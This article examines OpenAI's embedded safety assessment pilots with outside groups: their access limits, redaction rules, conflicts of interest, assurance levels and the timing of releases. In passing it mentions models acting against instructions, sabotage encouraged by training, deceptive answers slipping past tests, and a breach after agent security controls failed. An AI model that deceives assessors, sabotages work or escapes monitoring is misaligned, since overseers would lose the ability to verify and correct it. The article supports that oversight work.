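Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see selected tests, records of earlier training and testing, and safety case documents. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how each refusal affected its conclusions.

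Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Because the Hugging Face breach happened during internal tests, this rule could keep the public from learning about the sort of danger that led to the assessments. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which has the power to halt a release, will still receive the full, unredacted findings.

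Apollo Research has broader terms in some respects. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes work that covers training, testing and internal use. OpenAI can withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, it has agreed not to hide information merely because it looks bad. It also can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, according to terms quoted by thezvi.

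Apollo has less freedom to use what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions that somebody switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. Apollo could publish this if it found independent proof, such as a gap in the logs, or if OpenAI formally confirmed it. Without either, Apollo could report OpenAI's refusal to confirm it and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it could not repeat the engineer's claim. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company keep a true story out of the report if the employee's word is the only evidence.

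These terms are better than those of the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions. Apollo and Transluce can explain how the restrictions affected their work. Readers will know if evidence is missing, but they may still be unable to judge a conclusion that depends on it.

### Altman's promise and the dispute over access

Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the American radio network NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages. An ordinary employee can ask a colleague a question without prior approval, or learn from an old conversation that a test went badly.

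Limits on which employees assessors may interview can keep them from learning about a serious problem, even if the company applies the limits fairly. Suppose 200 people work on a model, 5 of them know about a serious problem, and the company approves 20 for interviews. If it picks the 20 at random, the chance of including at least one of the five is about 41 per cent. The company could raise that chance by choosing the people who know most, or lower it by choosing those least likely to complain. With access to internal messages, the assessors could look for the five themselves. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but this helps only if it already has some idea who the five are.

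METR's scope is also narrower than it wanted. In October it proposed that outside researchers should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. It wanted a broad survey of the ways a developer's models might act against their instructions. OpenAI limited the first phase to one training run, and acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. A single run is still a substantial subject, and METR can set its own priorities within it.

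thezvi welcomed the assessments but argued that they fell well short of Altman's pledge. He pointed out that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That makes them a poor substitute for the governance audit that Gomez and colleagues describe. An assessor could correctly conclude that a model's training did not encourage sabotage and never learn whether the right person had approved that training.

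The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October also objected. Mikita Balesni recalled that, in his last week at the company, outside assessors were negotiating for small improvements in access. Altman had already made his promise publicly, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Balesni was in a dispute with OpenAI, but Transluce's description of its access supports his main point.

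OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not approved in advance, and they can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with pilots, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more than that two months earlier.

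AI companies also reasonably fear that assessors could carry secrets to their competitors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, argues that having assessors work on site can reduce this risk, because the company can grant more access under stronger security controls. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate a concern. It also recommends that assessments cover the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls and permissions for those agents, and whether models behave as intended.

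OpenAI's four assessments concentrate on model behaviour and monitoring. None is mainly about the agents' security controls and permissions, although the Hugging Face breach began when such controls failed.

Anthropic's staff may share information with METR by default, except in certain excluded categories, whereas OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo's assessors may approach. Anthropic's approach should make it easier for METR to hear about problems it didn't know to ask about, provided that staff trust the rule and the exclusions stay narrow.

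### Payment, jobs and repeat invitations

Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and workspace. This removes the kind of fee that distorted the Gujarat audits. Apollo Research has announced to its supporters that it will change from a non-profit into a public benefit corporation. It could then rely more on customers and investors and less on donations, which would matter most if the companies it assesses became its customers.

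Goodfire works more closely with the developers. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training, correct unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. thezvi thought this looked much like contract work, and cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Its work could make models safer, and engineers who help debug a training run may notice problems that an outside inspector would miss. But they should not also do the final check of that run, because they would be judging their own fixes.

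Personal interests are harder to remove than fees. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at the company under assessment, past consulting for it and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator whose sister works at the company and, halfway through the assessment, offers him a job there at four times his salary. The evaluator also worries that the company won't invite him back if his report is unfavourable.

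Bak-Coleman's examples show gaps in the rules, but they don't show that any assessor has written a biased report. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols, which may deal with some of the problem. A cooling-off period, which bars an assessor from taking a job at the company for a time, would make a job offer less tempting but wouldn't stop the assessor from hoping to be invited back.

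The hope of repeat business puts pressure on assessors in these pilots. Transluce and OpenAI have not settled the details of the second assessment they plan for early 2027, so Transluce may have to publish its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the next. Plants in the reformed Gujarat scheme couldn't reward a lenient auditor with repeat business, but OpenAI chooses its own assessors. Transluce's right to publish refused requests gives it some protection, because readers would notice if it suddenly lost access after a harsh report.

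### The AI Assurance Levels

"Independently assessed" could describe six days on site or a permanent inspection team. In January 2026 researchers proposed four *AI Assurance Levels* to make such differences clear. The levels apply to outside audits that use deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. AAL-1, the lowest, is an audit of the company's systems over a limited period. AAL-4, the highest, is continuous verification that is meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

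OpenAI's pilots are closest to AAL-1, because they are temporary and use non-public information. They may fall short of even that level, since Transluce is examining a selection of tests and METR a single training run. The assessments by Apollo, METR and Transluce could supply parts of an AAL-1 audit, but they don't cover whether OpenAI follows its own rules. Goodfire's work for OpenAI's researchers fits the scale least well.

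None of the pilots comes near AAL-4. They end within months and rely on OpenAI to provide honest and complete records. Suppose a company carried out 40 large training runs and gave an assessor the logs of 36. The assessor could study those logs perfectly and never suspect that four were missing. To catch the omission, she would need a second source, such as records of computing use that the research team couldn't edit. Access to more of the company's models wouldn't help unless she could also check that the list of models was complete.

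The employee-like access Anthropic has promised could support a higher level than OpenAI's pilots, but access alone doesn't determine the level. Employees can be deceived too, and most never try to verify what colleagues tell them.

### Assessing a claim and approving a release

Even after an AAL-4 audit, the company would still have to decide whether to release the model. Suppose a safety case claims that OpenAI's tests catch 90 per cent of deceptive answers, and an outside assessor finds that they catch only 70 per cent. The assessor has shown that the claim is false, but the approver still has to decide whether 70 per cent is enough, given the harm that the missed answers could do, the other safeguards and the drawbacks of waiting.

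An assessor's findings can affect a release decision only if they arrive before it is made. Transluce can take a disagreement about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the SSC, which will also receive Transluce's full findings. But the published terms don't commit OpenAI to hold any release until the report is ready. If OpenAI launched a model in the fifth week of the six-week pilot, the committee might learn about a flaw in the tests only after customers had begun to use the model. Someone inside the company would have to coordinate the launch date with the assessor's timetable.

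Giving outside assessors a veto would solve the timing problem but create others. Like any checker with no stake in the launch date, they might refuse to accept even a tiny risk. A company might also invite only assessors it expected to say yes. And an assessor who had approved a release would then have a stake in it, because any fault she found afterwards would count against her own decision.
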